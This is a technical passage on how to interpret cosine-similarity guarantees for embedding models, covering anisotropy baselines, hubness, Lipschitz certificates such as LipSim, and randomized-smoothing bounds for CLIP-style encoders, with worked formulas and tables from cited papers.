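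A few dominant directions do more harm. In GPT-2, a single coordinate holds 41% of the variance, so it largely determines every dot product. Parupudi classed nine encoders as crowded because one coordinate held more than 1% of the variance. For these encoders, the rank correlation between cosine similarity and the correct answers averaged 0.32. Removing the ten directions with the most variance raised it to 0.42, whereas removing ten random directions barely changed how cosine compared with the other measures. Parupudi cautions that the top directions may also carry other things, so the experiment does not cleanly prove cause. The data were mostly short English texts.

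In *Redundancy, Isotropy, and Intrinsic Dimensionality of Prompt-based Text Embeddings*, Tsukagoshi and Sasano (2025) counted dimensions another way. They studied models that take an instruction along with the text, such as a request to embed it for search or for clustering. For 10,000 passages from Wikipedia, they calculated the ratio between each embedding's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours. The distribution of this ratio shows how many dimensions the data occupy locally, even if they lie on a curved surface. This number can differ from the effective dimension, which depends on the overall variances.

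Their estimates for the instruction-following models ran from about 11 to 81, although three of the four models produce vectors with 3,584 or 4,096 coordinates. For E5-Mistral, the estimate was 13 with clustering instructions and 51 with search-query instructions, so a baseline or dimension measured under one instruction may be wrong for the same model under another.

Tsukagoshi and Sasano also tried deleting coordinates. Keeping only the first quarter of them lowered scores very little on any of the tasks, and picking coordinates at random worked about as well. One model, gte-Qwen2, scored higher on text classification with 2 of its 3,584 coordinates than E5-large did with all 1,024. Search tasks needed more coordinates, and gte-Qwen2 lost about 1.5 points on them with 512.

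Levi and Gilboa (2024), in *The Double-Ellipsoid Geometry of CLIP*, found that CLIP's image and text embeddings lie on two separate ellipsoid shells, neither centred at the origin. Image embeddings therefore share one offset and text embeddings share another, so the baseline cosine similarity between two unrelated images can differ from that between an image and an unrelated caption. The certificates of Xia and colleagues compare a clean image with its attacked version, so the baseline between images is the one to use when judging whether their threshold of 0.5 is high.

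Levi and Gilboa also prove that an item's similarity to the mean vector gives an accurate estimate of its average similarity to all other items. For unit vectors, this is because the average of u · v over all v is the dot product of u with the average of the v's. An image whose embedding points close to the mean direction therefore has a higher baseline similarity than an unusual image.

### Hubs and nearest neighbours

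In a search over embeddings, some items can appear among the nearest neighbours of a great many queries. Radovanović and colleagues (2010) called such items hubs and linked them to high dimension. A short calculation with centred Gaussian vectors shows how they arise. The squared distance between an item x and a query y is

‖x − y‖² = ‖x‖² − 2 x · y + ‖y‖²

For a given query y, ‖y‖² is the same for every item x. The term 2 x · y varies between items with a standard deviation of about 2√d, and it may bring an item closer to one query but move it farther from another. The term ‖x‖² has a standard deviation of √(2d) and does not depend on the query. If an item's squared length is two standard deviations below average, this term lowers its squared distance to every query by 2√(2d) relative to an item of average squared length. This reduction is 1.4 times the standard deviation of the query-dependent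 term for any d.

Scaling all vectors to length 1 removes this advantage. But cosine similarity still has hubs if the vectors share an offset, because an item close to the mean direction has a higher baseline similarity to every query. A certified bound may therefore be above the average baseline but below the clean embedding's similarity to an irrelevant hub.

Search on embeddings with thousands of coordinates works well in practice, which would be puzzling if all distances were nearly equal. In *Breaking the Curse of Dimensionality*, Lakshman, Munyampirwa and colleagues (2025) try to explain this with the relative-variance criterion of Beyer and colleagues and of Durrant and Kabán. For centred Gaussian data, the relative variance of the squared distance is 2 divided by the effective dimension. Adding coordinates therefore preserves some contrast between near and far points as long as the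 effective dimension stays limited.

Lakshman and colleagues extend the criterion to three kinds of search.

- Some systems represent each text by several vectors. One can match each query vector with its nearest vector in the document and add up the distances, or one can average the distances over all pairs. They prove that matching preserves the contrast under certain conditions and that averaging can destroy it. In their counterexample, every document contains each vector together with its opposite, so the average cancels out.
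- Other systems add a penalty to the distance of items that fail a filter, such as a shop's "free shipping" label. A large enough penalty guarantees contrast even where there was none before. This guarantee is weaker than it may sound, since the contrast can come entirely from the gap between items that pass the filter and items that fail it. Those that pass may still be nearly equidistant.
- Sparse embeddings have tens of thousands of coordinates, nearly all of them zero. Contrast survives if a few coordinates carry most of the weight and if queries and documents share enough of them. In simulations, neither property was sufficient without the other.

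Lakshman and colleagues report that real embeddings satisfy the conditions of their theorems for matched and sparse vectors, but their plots of contrast against dimension use synthetic data. A trained model's vectors have a fixed number of coordinates, so they provide only an indirect test of a theorem about what happens as the dimension grows without limit.

### Does cosine similarity lose its meaning in high dimensions?

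In *Surpassing Cosine Similarity for Multidimensional Comparisons*, Tessari, Yao and Hogan (2024) compare sentence embeddings with random vectors. They simulated random vectors, whose cosine similarities concentrate around a fixed value, and then embedded 8,628 pairs of sentences with all-MiniLM-L6-v2. Within the given pairs, many of which were close in meaning, the most common similarity was about 0.8. Among all 74 million combinations of sentences it was 0, which they could not distinguish from the value for random vectors. They consider this a strong limitation of cosine similarity and propose a rescaled Euclidean distance instead.

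Their experiment supports the opposite conclusion at least as well. Nearly all of the 74 million combinations pair a sentence with an unrelated one, so their similarity should be near 0, and the given pairs stand out clearly. A moderate similarity is informative because the similarities between unrelated vectors vary so little. In three dimensions, two random directions often have a cosine of 0.3 or more, but in 768 dimensions this is practically impossible.

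In *Node Similarities Under Random Projections*, Tadić, Becker and Neville (2025) compress long vectors to q coordinates by multiplying them by a random matrix. The cosine similarity after compression varies around the original value with a standard deviation of about (1 − cos²)/√q, so it becomes more precise as q grows. For an original similarity of 0.5, the standard deviation is about 0.075 with 100 coordinates and 0.024 with 1,000.

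The proposed replacement has problems too. For vectors of a given dimension, it subtracts one constant from the Euclidean distance and multiplies the result by another, so it ranks pairs exactly as Euclidean distance does. In Parupudi's comparison, Euclidean distance ranked pairs no better than cosine similarity on well-spread encoders and slightly worse on crowded ones. Tessari and colleagues advise against using their measure on vectors of length 1, which many embedding models output.

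Trained embeddings have a low effective dimension, so their cosines vary more than those of random directions. With an effective dimension of 142, the centred embeddings of all-MiniLM-L6 should have cosines with a standard deviation of about 0.084, compared with 0.051 for random directions in 384 dimensions. A common defence of cosine similarity is that the results for random directions therefore hardly apply, but a low effective dimension is not what makes an embedding useful. Replacing cosine similarity helped most on GPT-2, which has an effective dimension of about 2. Parupudi's well-spread encoders, where cosine worked best, mostly had much higher effective dimensions than the crowded ones. An embedding's usefulness depends on how far related pairs stand out from unrelated ones. Tessari and colleagues are right that you can't judge this from the cosine alone, because the same similarity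 can be exceptional in one model and ordinary in another.

### Reading a certified bound against the baseline

A certified bound therefore has to be compared with the measured average similarity between unrelated texts in the same model. A bound of 0.6 would be strong for all-mpnet-base, where that average is 0.016. For E5-large, where it is 0.696, the same bound would allow the attacked embedding to be less similar to the original than an average unrelated text is.

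When a bound T exceeds the baseline b, subtracting the mean vector gives an estimate of how much the bound guarantees. If both embeddings have unit length and a typical similarity to the mean, their cosine after the subtraction is about (T − b)/(1 − b). For E5-large, a bound of 0.8 then corresponds to about 0.34. This is an estimate and not a new guarantee, because an attacker might push the embedding to an atypical position.

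The spread of cosine similarities matters as well as their average. For all-mpnet-base, an effective dimension of 170 implies a standard deviation of about 0.077, so roughly one unrelated pair in seven would meet a bound of 0.1, even though that bound is above the baseline.

The baseline should use the same kind of input, the same instruction and the same treatment of signs as the certificate. For randomized smoothing, it should also come from the smoothed model, since the certificate applies to that model's vectors. Heavy noise makes different inputs harder to tell apart, so their averaged embeddings move closer together. In the extreme case, the noise hides the input and every image gets nearly the same embedding. The baseline is then close to 1, and even a certified bound of 0.95 could be trivial.

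## When must any guarantee on cosine similarity become trivial?

Many certificates first prove that no change within the budget can move the model's output vector by more than some distance a, then convert a into a bound on cosine similarity. The conversion is geometric and depends only on the ratio of a to the length c of the clean vector.

### The worst displacement

Suppose the clean vector u has length c, and an attack adds a vector w of length a at an angle θ to u. The part of u + w that points along u is c + a cos θ. Dividing it by the length of u + w gives

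cos(u, u + w) = (c + a cos θ) / √(c² + 2ac cos θ + a²)

The attacker chooses θ. Setting the derivative with respect to cos θ to zero gives

c² + 2ac cos θ + a² = c(c + a cos θ)

which simplifies to cos θ = −a/c. At this angle the numerator is (c² − a²)/c and the denominator is √(c² − a²), so for a < c

lowest cosine = √(1 − a²/c²)

The worst displacement therefore points slightly backwards. The new vector can end anywhere in a ball of radius a around the end of u. The line from the origin to this ball that makes the largest angle with u is tangent to the ball, so it is perpendicular to the radius at the point of contact. This radius is the worst displacement, which is therefore at a right angle to the new vector, and the sine of the angle between the old and new vectors is a/c.

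Once a exceeds c, the ball contains the origin and the attacker can reach every direction. Moving the vector straight back by more than c reverses it, so the bound is −1. The lowest cosine is still 0.14 at a = 0.99c, but it drops to −1 as soon as a exceeds c.

A random displacement in high dimensions is nearly perpendicular to u, so cos θ is about 0 and the cosine similarity is about 1/√(1 + a²/c²).

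| a/c | Lowest possible cosine | Cosine after a random displacement |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.995 |
| 0.5 | 0.866 | 0.894 |
| 0.9 | 0.436 | 0.743 |
| 2 | −1 | 0.447 |
| 3 | −1 | 0.316 |

For small displacements, both columns are close to 1 − a²/(2c²). Wang and Kong prove a bound for attributions that has the form of the right-hand column, although their bound is meant to cover the worst case.

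Users often care about the similarity to a third vector, such as a caption's embedding. *LORE* (2025), a method for fine-tuning image encoders, proves that if an embedding moves by at most a fraction a/c of its length, its cosine with any fixed vector changes by at most 2a/c. For a/c = 0.5, that limit is 1. The angle formula gives a tighter limit of 0.52, because the embedding can turn by at most 30°, which moves its unit vector by at most 0.52. Xia and colleagues get exact limits by adding the largest possible turn to the original angle and subtracting it. A photograph with similarity 0.30 to a caption is at an angle of 72.5° to it, so after a turn of up to 30° the similarity lies between −0.22 and 0.74.

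### Encoders that cannot stretch distances much

To use this geometry, one needs to know how far an input change can move the output. The Lipschitz constant L of an encoder is the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs. A change of length ε then moves the output by at most Lε. If all outputs have length 1, the identity between distance and cosine gives

cos(g(x), g(x + δ)) ≥ 1 − (Lε)²/2

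The bound reaches 0 at ε = √2/L and −1 at ε = 2/L. At ε = 1/L it is 0.5, higher than the 0 the displacement formula would give, because here the attacker cannot shorten the vector.

Measuring distance along the unit sphere gives a slightly better bound. As the input moves in a straight line from x to x + δ, the output traces a path of length at most Lε on the sphere. The angle between the ends of the path, in radians, cannot exceed its length, so the cosine is at least cos(Lε) for any Lε up to π. This bound reaches 0 at about ε = 1.57/L and −1 at about ε = 3.14/L. At ε = 2/L it is still about −0.42, so the simpler bound becomes trivial there only because it uses the straight-line distance through the sphere.

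Finding a small valid L is the hard part. *Lipschitz Thinking* (Brau, Piras and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on networks with a known constant, explains that multiplying the constants of the individual layers gives a safe upper limit, but usually one that is far too high. Suppose one layer doubles the first coordinate and halves the second, and the next layer does the reverse. Each has constant 2, so the product is 4, but together they leave every vector unchanged, so their combined constant is 1. The excess can compound with depth. Ten layers with constant 2 have a product of 1,024, which brings the simpler bound to −1 at a budget of about 0.002, or half a step in a single pixel value.

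Underestimating L makes the certificate invalid. The power method, a common way to estimate a layer's constant, approaches the true value from below, so stopping it early gives too small an L.

Attention layers, the core of the transformer, have no Lipschitz constant over all possible inputs, because the input also determines the weights that the layer applies to it. A smooth network does have a finite constant on images with pixel values between 0 and 1, but it may be too large to give a useful guarantee. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer certified at budgets comparable to those for convolutional networks.

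### LipSim

In *LipSim*, Ghazanfari, Araujo and colleagues (2023) built a similarity measure from layers that each have Lipschitz constant 1. They wanted to replace DreamSim, which joins the embeddings of three transformers into one vector per image and defines the distance between two images as 1 minus the cosine similarity of their vectors. DreamSim agrees well with human judgments of similarity but is easy to attack. When they changed 500 ImageNet photographs, each by an ℓ2 length of at most 1, the average DreamSim distance between a photograph and its attacked copy was about 0.6, which corresponds to a cosine similarity of about 0.4.

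LipSim has 20 convolutional and 7 linear layers. Each layer subtracts a correction from its input, and the correction is scaled so that the layer cannot move two inputs farther apart. The network then scales each output vector to length 1, which cannot increase the distance between two vectors if both were at least that long before. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained the network to reproduce DreamSim's embeddings on ImageNet, then fine-tuned it on NIGHTS, a dataset of human judgments about which of two variations is more similar to a reference image.

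All the clean images in NIGHTS met this length condition, but an attack could still make the raw vector shorter than 1, and then the bound 1 − ε²/2 would not apply. The displacement formula still would. If the clean image's raw vector has length c and an attack moves it by at most ε, the cosine is at least √(1 − ε²/c²) for any ε below c. For example, if c = 3 and ε = 1, the cosine is at least 0.94.

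Adding the same long vector to every output raises the bound without improving the encoder. It makes c in that formula large and brings both the bound and the baseline similarity close to 1. LipSim adds a constant vector to its outputs to keep them long enough, so a high bound for LipSim may exclude less than it appears to.

For the choice between two variations, Ghazanfari and colleagues prove a more useful guarantee. Suppose the reference has similarity 0.8 with one variation and 0.7 with the other, a margin of 0.1. Moving the reference's unit vector by at most ε changes this margin by at most ε times the distance between the two variations' embeddings. The choice therefore stays the same as long as ε is below the certified radius, which is the margin divided by that distance. If the variations have similarity 0.9 with each other, their embeddings are 0.447 apart and the certified radius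 is 0.22. An earlier theorem for general classifiers would give half the margin, or 0.05. Rescaling the attacked vector cannot change which variation is more similar to the reference, so this guarantee holds even if the attack makes the raw vector shorter than 1.

The version that Ghazanfari and colleagues trained with the largest margin matched human judgments on 82.9% of clean NIGHTS examples. The table lists its certified results beside the cosine bound 1 − ε²/2, assuming the length condition holds.

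| ℓ2 budget | Lower bound on cosine | Examples certified as correct |
|---|---|---|
| 36/255 ≈ 0.14 | 0.990 | 66.4% |
| 72/255 ≈ 0.28 | 0.960 | 44.9% |
| 108/255 ≈ 0.42 | 0.910 | 23.5% |

Most certified choices are lost while the cosine bound is still above 0.9, because the two variations often look about equally similar to the reference. Training with a smaller margin raised the clean score to 85.6% but cut the certified share at 0.42 to 11.2%.

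Attacks did much less damage than the certificate allows for. Ghazanfari and colleagues report 61.8% agreement for the smaller-margin version at a budget of 3, where 1 − ε²/2 is below −1 and the bound excludes nothing. In *Adversarially Robust CLIP Models Can Induce Better (Robust) Perceptual Metrics*, Croce, Schlarmann and colleagues (2025) attacked published LipSim models at the same budget and measured 46.6% agreement for the smaller margin and 53.1% for the larger. They also fine-tuned CLIP models on attacked images. The best of these kept 84.5% at that budget and scored 95.0% on clean images, compared with 85.1% for the larger-margin LipSim, but the fine-tuned models have no proven guarantee.

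Certified networks have since become much larger. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) replaced convolutions with simple shifts of the image features and scaled networks with Lipschitz constant 1 to between one and two billion parameters. It reports up to 8% higher certified accuracy on ImageNet than earlier networks of this type at an ℓ2 budget of 1. LipNeXt is a classifier, so its certified accuracy is the share of images whose correct label is certified, not a bound on cosine similarity.

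### When an unrelated input lies within the budget

Better training or a tighter proof can raise a bound only so far. Suppose x is a photograph of a dog and y a photograph of a lorry, and the distance between them is at most ε. The attacker may then replace x with y, so any valid bound T for x must satisfy

T ≤ cos(g(x), g(y))

This ceiling applies to every certification method, including Lipschitz certificates and randomized smoothing, because it comes from the model's actual outputs within the budget. When similarities between unrelated inputs concentrate near the baseline, a single unrelated input within the budget lowers the ceiling to about that level. If there are many, the least similar one sets the ceiling. Among a million random vectors in 768 output dimensions, the least similar has a cosine of about −0.17, by symmetry with the most similar at about 0.17.

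This limit does not apply to an encoder that gives every image the same vector, but only because its baseline is also 1. The ceiling falls only for encoders that distinguish unrelated inputs, as any useful encoder must.

The ceiling starts to matter when the budget reaches half the distance between x and y. Suppose g(x) and g(y) are perpendicular, and let m be the image halfway between x and y. The angles from g(m) to g(x) and to g(y) must add up to at least 90°, so at least one is 45° or more. With a budget of half the distance, at least one of the two photographs therefore has a true worst-case cosine of 0.71 or less.

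### How far apart are images?

The squared difference between two independent, uniformly random pixel values between 0 and 1 averages 1/6. A 224 × 224 colour image has 150,528 such values, so two random images of that size are about √(150,528/6) ≈ 158 apart in the ℓ2 norm. Two random 32 × 32 colour images are about 23 apart. The distance concentrates around these values, with a standard deviation of only about 0.24 in either case.

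Natural images of different classes can be much closer than that. Risse, Göpfert and Göpfert (2020), in *How to compare adversarial robustness of classifiers from a global perspective*, measured the distance from each image in several collections to the nearest image of a different class.

| Collection | Input dimension | Smallest distance to another class | Largest | Two images of random pixels |
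|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 784 | 3.03 | 10.18 | 11.4 |
| German traffic signs | 3,072 | 0.90 | 19.54 | 22.6 |
| CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles) | 3,072 | 3.61 | 18.57 | 22.6 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 12,288 | 5.24 | 47.49 | 45.3 |

The closest images in each collection are much closer to each other than random-pixel images are. For the closest pair of traffic signs, the ceiling already applies at a budget of 0.90, which is the same order of magnitude as the budgets in certification experiments.

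Enlarging a 64 × 64 image to 224 × 224 by repeating pixels multiplies all ℓ2 distances by 3.5, so the closest pair in Tiny ImageNet would be about 18 apart. This is only a rough guide to how large a perturbation must be to turn one photograph into an unrelated one, since a larger collection would contain closer pairs, and some images of different classes have related content. A much smaller perturbation can also change what an image means. Turning a white patch of 5 × 5 pixels black moves the image an ℓ2 distance of √75 ≈ 8.7, and in some images that would erase an object the encoder should represent.

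### What a better method could still gain

At budgets below half the distance between classes, the ceiling from other classes still allows a perfect guarantee. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove the corresponding result for classifiers in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. If every two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, a classifier that labels each input by the nearest class is both accurate and robust to changes of length up to r, because such a change cannot bring another class closer than the original one.

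A small adaptation gives an embedding with one coordinate for each class, equal to r minus the distance from the input to that class, or to 0 if this is negative. A clean image has exactly one coordinate above 0, and that coordinate remains the only positive one after any change shorter than r. The vector may get shorter, but its direction stays the same. The certified cosine is therefore 1 for every budget below r, while images of different classes have cosine 0. For the CIFAR-10 images that Risse and colleagues measured, r would be 1.8.

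This encoder is little more than an existence proof. Building it requires knowing in advance where each class lies, and it discards everything about an image except its class. However, Yang and colleagues found that the classes in common image datasets are far enough apart for such classifiers to exist. In the ℓ∞ norm, the smallest distance between CIFAR-10 training images of different classes was 0.212, compared with a usual attack budget of 0.031. For a subset of ImageNet, after they removed a few duplicates and very noisy images, the smallest distance was 0.180 and the budget was 0.005.

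*Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier* (2018) reached a more pessimistic result using a generative model of CIFAR-10, a network that turns 100 random numbers into an image. The paper predicts that any classifier can be fooled on a quarter of such images by a change no longer than a tenth of the image's length, which is about 2.8 for an image with a root-mean-square pixel value of 0.5. The results differ because a smooth generator produces blends between classes, and a classifier has to put its boundary among them, whereas Yang and colleagues assume a gap between classes. We cannot tell from a finite dataset whether natural images have such a gap. Even under the pessimistic assumption, one of the most robust classifiers of the time withstood changes only about a tenth as large as the limit.

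Requiring one Lipschitz constant everywhere also weakens the guarantee, because the embedding cannot stay still near each image and turn quickly in between. To make two images at distance D perpendicular, an encoder with unit-length outputs must turn by π/2 radians over that distance, so its Lipschitz constant L is at least π/(2D). With the smallest such L, the bound cos(Lε) falls to 0.92 when the perturbation budget ε is D/4, to 0.71 at D/2, and to 0 at D, where the ceiling is also 0. For D = 18, the smallest L is about 0.09. An encoder with L = 1 has a bound of 0 at a budget of 1.57, less than a tenth of D.

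Any useful encoder's guarantee must therefore become trivial by the time the budget is large enough to reach an unrelated input. For photographs of 224 × 224 pixels, that may mean an ℓ2 budget in the tens, or less where a small edit changes the content. Xia and colleagues, and Wang and Kong, already get weak guarantees on images of this kind at budgets of 0.5 to 2, which are too small to reach an unrelated photograph. Those guarantees must be weak either because the proof is loose or because the model's output really does change that much under small, well-chosen edits.

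## How far does a guarantee from Gaussian noise reach?

The cosine guarantees of Xia and colleagues are based on randomized smoothing, which works with any network because the proof concerns only the average output under noise. A Lipschitz certificate, by contrast, requires a network whose layers hardly stretch distances.

### Noise along one direction

*Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing* (Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter, 2019) proved the standard result, which is about classifiers. To classify an image x, the method adds independent normal noise of standard deviation σ to every pixel value, runs the classifier on many noisy copies, and returns the most common result.

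The noise is much larger than the attacks it protects against. For a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels and σ = 0.5, the noise vector has a length of about 0.5 × √150,528 ≈ 194, nearly 400 times the length of an attack with ℓ2 norm 0.5. But the proof depends only on the part of the noise along the attack. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so this part is a single normal variable with standard deviation σ, whatever the input dimension.

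An attack of length ε shifts the cloud of noisy copies by ε in the attack's direction and leaves the perpendicular directions unchanged. The overlap between the old and new clouds therefore depends only on the ratio ε/σ. When ε equals σ, they share about 62% of their probability, regardless of image size.

Suppose the classifier answers "dog" for a share p of the noisy copies of x. Copies that lie far back along the attack direction become rarer after the shift, and those farther forward become more common. The shift does the most harm if the classifier answers "dog" for exactly the copies that lie farthest back. The worst classifier therefore has a flat boundary perpendicular to the attack, at a distance of Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations from x. The attack brings the centre of the cloud ε/σ standard deviations closer to this boundary, so the share of "dog" answers afterwards is at least

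Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ε/σ)

With p = 0.95 and ε = σ = 0.5, the boundary starts 1.64 standard deviations away and ends up 0.64 away, which leaves "dog" with 74% of the answers. "Dog" keeps its majority for every ε below σΦ⁻¹(p), which is 0.82 here. If the runner-up class has a known share q of the answers, the certified radius is σ(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q))/2.

A classifier with a flat boundary fails just beyond this radius, so no proof that uses only p and q can certify a larger one. The remaining way to improve the guarantee is to make the classifier more consistent under noise. In *Provably Robust Deep Learning via Adversarially Trained Smoothed Classifiers* (2019), Salman, Yang and colleagues did this by training on attacks against the smoothed classifier. For perturbations of ℓ2 norm up to 0.5, this raised the share of ImageNet photographs with a certified correct label from 49% to 56%, with the same formula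 for the radius.

Nobody can compute p exactly for a neural network, so Cohen and colleagues estimate it from 100,000 noisy copies of the input and use a lower limit on p that holds with 99.9% confidence. Even if every copy is classified the same way, this limit stays slightly below 1, which caps the certified radius at a little under 4σ.

### From votes to cosine similarity

The same formula holds for the average of any score between 0 and 1. Let H(x) be the average of such a score h over noisy copies of x. By the lemma, Φ⁻¹(H(x)) changes by at most ε/σ when x moves a distance ε.

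The proof bounds how fast H can change. As x moves in some direction, H changes at a rate equal to the average of h times the noise component in that direction, divided by σ². For a given average H = p, this rate is highest when h jumps from 0 to 1 at a flat boundary, and it then equals the height of the bell curve at Φ⁻¹(p), divided by σ. The slope of Φ⁻¹ at p is 1 divided by that height, so the heights cancel and Φ⁻¹(H) changes at a rate of at most 1/σ.

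To apply the lemma to embeddings, Xia and colleagues turn cosine similarity into a score between 0 and 1. Let f be an encoder with outputs of length 1, and let g(x) be the average of f over noisy copies of x. Hold the clean image x fixed and give every other image x′ the score

h(x′) = (1 + cos(f(x′), f(x))) / 2

This score is 1 if the embeddings of x′ and x have the same direction and 0 if they are opposite. Let m be the average cosine similarity between f(x) and the embeddings of noisy copies of x. The average score at x is S = (1 + m)/2. The lemma implies that the average score at an attacked image x + δ is at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ).

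Averaging dot products with a fixed vector gives the same result as averaging the vectors first and then taking the dot product. So

g(x + δ) · f(x) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

To get a cosine similarity, one still has to divide by the length of g(x + δ), which is at most 1 because it is an average of unit vectors. If the right-hand side is positive, dividing can only raise the left-hand side, and the bound carries over:

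cos(g(x + δ), f(x)) ≥ 2Φ(Φ⁻¹(S) − ε/σ) − 1

Dividing a negative number by a length below 1 makes it more negative. For example, a dot product of −0.1 with an averaged vector of length 0.2 gives a cosine of −0.5. The theorem therefore applies only to budgets ε below σΦ⁻¹(S), which keeps the bound positive.

Beyond that budget the certified bound is −1, which is trivial in the strict sense. Suppose an encoder outputs u on one side of a flat boundary and −u on the other, and the input is on the u side. The averaged vector is always a multiple of u. As the attack moves the input toward the boundary, the multiple shrinks to zero. Past the boundary, the averaged vector points the opposite way, and its cosine with f(x) is −1. The formula continues smoothly below zero, but its negative values are not valid lower bounds on the cosine.

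The bound reaches 0 when the worst-case encoder gives u and −u equally often. This point is the same for embeddings of 2 coordinates as for 2,000, because neither the input dimension nor the output dimension appears in the formula. The bound's fall to 0 is therefore unrelated to the near-perpendicularity of random vectors, which increases with dimension.

### A worked example

If σ = 0.5 and an image's noisy copies have an average cosine similarity of 0.9 with the clean embedding, then S = 0.95 and Φ⁻¹(S) = 1.645. At a budget of 0.25, the bound is 2Φ(1.145) − 1 ≈ 0.75. The bound reaches 0 at a budget of 0.5 × 1.645 ≈ 0.82. The table adds a less stable image and a more stable one.

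| Mean cosine under noise | Bound at ε = 0 | At 0.25 | At 0.5 | At 0.75 | Budget at which it reaches 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 0.70 | 0.41 | 0.03 | none | 0.52 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.75 | 0.48 | 0.12 | 0.82 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.88 | 0.72 | 1.29 |

The bound starts at the mean cosine rather than at 1 because it compares the smoothed embedding of the attacked image with the ordinary embedding of the clean one, and smoothing alone makes these differ. The matching baseline is the average cosine between the smoothed embedding of one image and the ordinary embedding of an unrelated one. If that baseline were 0.3, the bound for the middle image would become trivial in the weaker sense at a budget of 0.63.

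Greater stability extends the guarantee's reach slowly. Raising the mean cosine from 0.9 to 0.999 would only double the zero point, to 1.65, which is still far below the distances between photographs of different classes.

### Results for three encoders

An ordinary encoder has been trained on few images as noisy as these, and its embeddings of the noisy copies scatter widely. Retraining a large encoder takes a lot of computation, so Xia and colleagues leave it unchanged and add two smaller networks. The first, a denoiser with about 10 million parameters, cleans each noisy copy before the encoder processes it. They train it to recover both the clean image and the clean embedding. The second, the mapper, then corrects the encoder's output. They train it to bring the embedding closer to the clean one while preserving the mean and spread of each coordinate, so that a system built on the original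 embeddings can still use the new ones.

The theorem covers this arrangement because the lemma makes no assumption about how the score is computed. One can treat the denoiser, encoder and mapper as a single encoder and compare its average output with the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

Xia and colleagues tested CLIP and two similar encoders, SigLIP 2 and EVA-CLIP. They trained the added networks on 5,000 photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, then certified 2,500 other photographs from the same classes, using 10,000 noisy copies of each. The results might be worse for less familiar kinds of image. For σ = 0.5, the table gives the share of photographs with a certified bound above 0.5 and the average budget up to which the bound stays above that value.

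| Encoder | Denoiser and mapper | ε = 0.125 | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.5 | 0.75 | Average certified radius |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | no | 35.6% | 2.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.101 |
| CLIP | yes | 99.5% | 94.3% | 72.0% | 37.2% | 0.8% | 0.455 |
| SigLIP 2 | no | 51.8% | 5.6% | 0.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.134 |
| SigLIP 2 | yes | 99.7% | 98.1% | 85.6% | 56.4% | 2.3% | 0.514 |
| EVA-CLIP | no | 2.6% | 0.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.009 |
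| EVA-CLIP | yes | 90.9% | 74.0% | 50.0% | 22.0% | 0.0% | 0.363 |

Each percentage also shows how stable the embeddings are under noise, because the formula gives a bound above 0.5 only when the mean cosine m is above 0.906 at a budget of 0.5, or above 0.970 at a budget of 0.75. With the added networks, 37.2% of the CLIP embeddings exceed 0.906 and only 0.8% exceed 0.970. A small difference in stability therefore determines whether an image keeps a useful guarantee at these budgets. CLIP's average radius of 0.455 corresponds to a mean cosine of about 0.89, so the image in the worked example is fairly typical.

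These percentages may be slightly too high for a strict guarantee, because Xia and colleagues compute the radius from the estimated score rather than from a lower confidence limit. They do use a lower confidence limit, as Cohen and colleagues do, for the smoothed classifier in their comparison. For 10,000 scores between 0 and 1, a standard worst-case margin at 99.9% confidence is 0.019. Subtracting it from S = 0.95 would lower the zero point in the worked example from 0.82 to 0.74. A margin based on how much the scores vary would probably be much smaller.

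### Why not simply add more noise?

If S stayed the same, doubling σ would double the zero point σΦ⁻¹(S). But S falls as σ grows, because noisier copies are harder to recognise. Without the added networks, doubling σ from 0.25 to 0.5 reduced CLIP's average certified radius from 0.118 to 0.101 and EVA-CLIP's from 0.068 to 0.009.

With the denoiser and mapper, however, the same doubling of σ raised CLIP's average radius from 0.267 to 0.455, because the typical mean cosine fell only from about 0.92 to about 0.89. At σ = 0.25, no photograph kept a certified bound above 0.5 at a budget of 0.5, because that would have required a mean cosine above 0.9925.

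Noise also lowers accuracy, as Cohen and colleagues found with ImageNet classifiers. Their smoothed classifier labelled 67% of unattacked photographs correctly at σ = 0.25, 57% at σ = 0.5 and 44% at σ = 1. At a budget of 3, the classifier with σ = 1 still certified the largest share of photographs, 12%.

Extreme noise would not make the bound useful, even though it makes g nearly constant. The theorem compares g with the ordinary embedding f(x), and there is no particular reason to expect an average that no longer depends on the image to resemble f(x).

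Larger images tolerate more noise. Enlarging a 56 × 56 pixel image to 224 × 224 turns each original pixel into a block of 16, and averaging over the block divides the noise by 4. Cohen and colleagues conclude that σ, and with it the certified radius, can increase with resolution. The benefit depends on how much of the added resolution repeats the same content.

### When a cosine bound secures a decision

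Suppose an image embedding z has similarity a_y with the correct caption and a_k with a competing caption, and the two captions have similarity ρ with each other. All three vectors have length 1. The ranking changes when z becomes equally similar to both captions, that is, perpendicular to the difference between their vectors.

The length of this difference is √(2(1 − ρ)), by the identity between distance and cosine. The component of z along it is therefore

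(a_y − a_k) / √(2(1 − ρ))

This is the sine of the smallest angle through which z must turn to reach the boundary. The cosine of that angle is

√(1 − (a_y − a_k)² / (2(1 − ρ)))

If the certified bound is above this threshold, the correct caption stays ahead of the competitor. For it to stay ahead of every competitor, the bound has to exceed the largest threshold.

For similarities of 0.30 and 0.25 and captions with similarity 0.8, the component is 0.05/√0.4 ≈ 0.079 and the threshold is about 0.997, so the embedding may turn by only 4.5°. At σ = 0.5, a guarantee would require a mean cosine under noise of 0.997 with no attack and 0.9995 with a budget of 0.25. The image in the worked example has a mean cosine of 0.9, so it gets no certificate for this decision at any budget.

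A classifier trained for particular classes can have far lower thresholds. If its output vector coincides with the vector for the correct class, and the class vectors are perpendicular to each other, the threshold is √(1 − 1/2) ≈ 0.71. The output can then turn 45° before the label changes.

### Classification and retrieval certify different vectors

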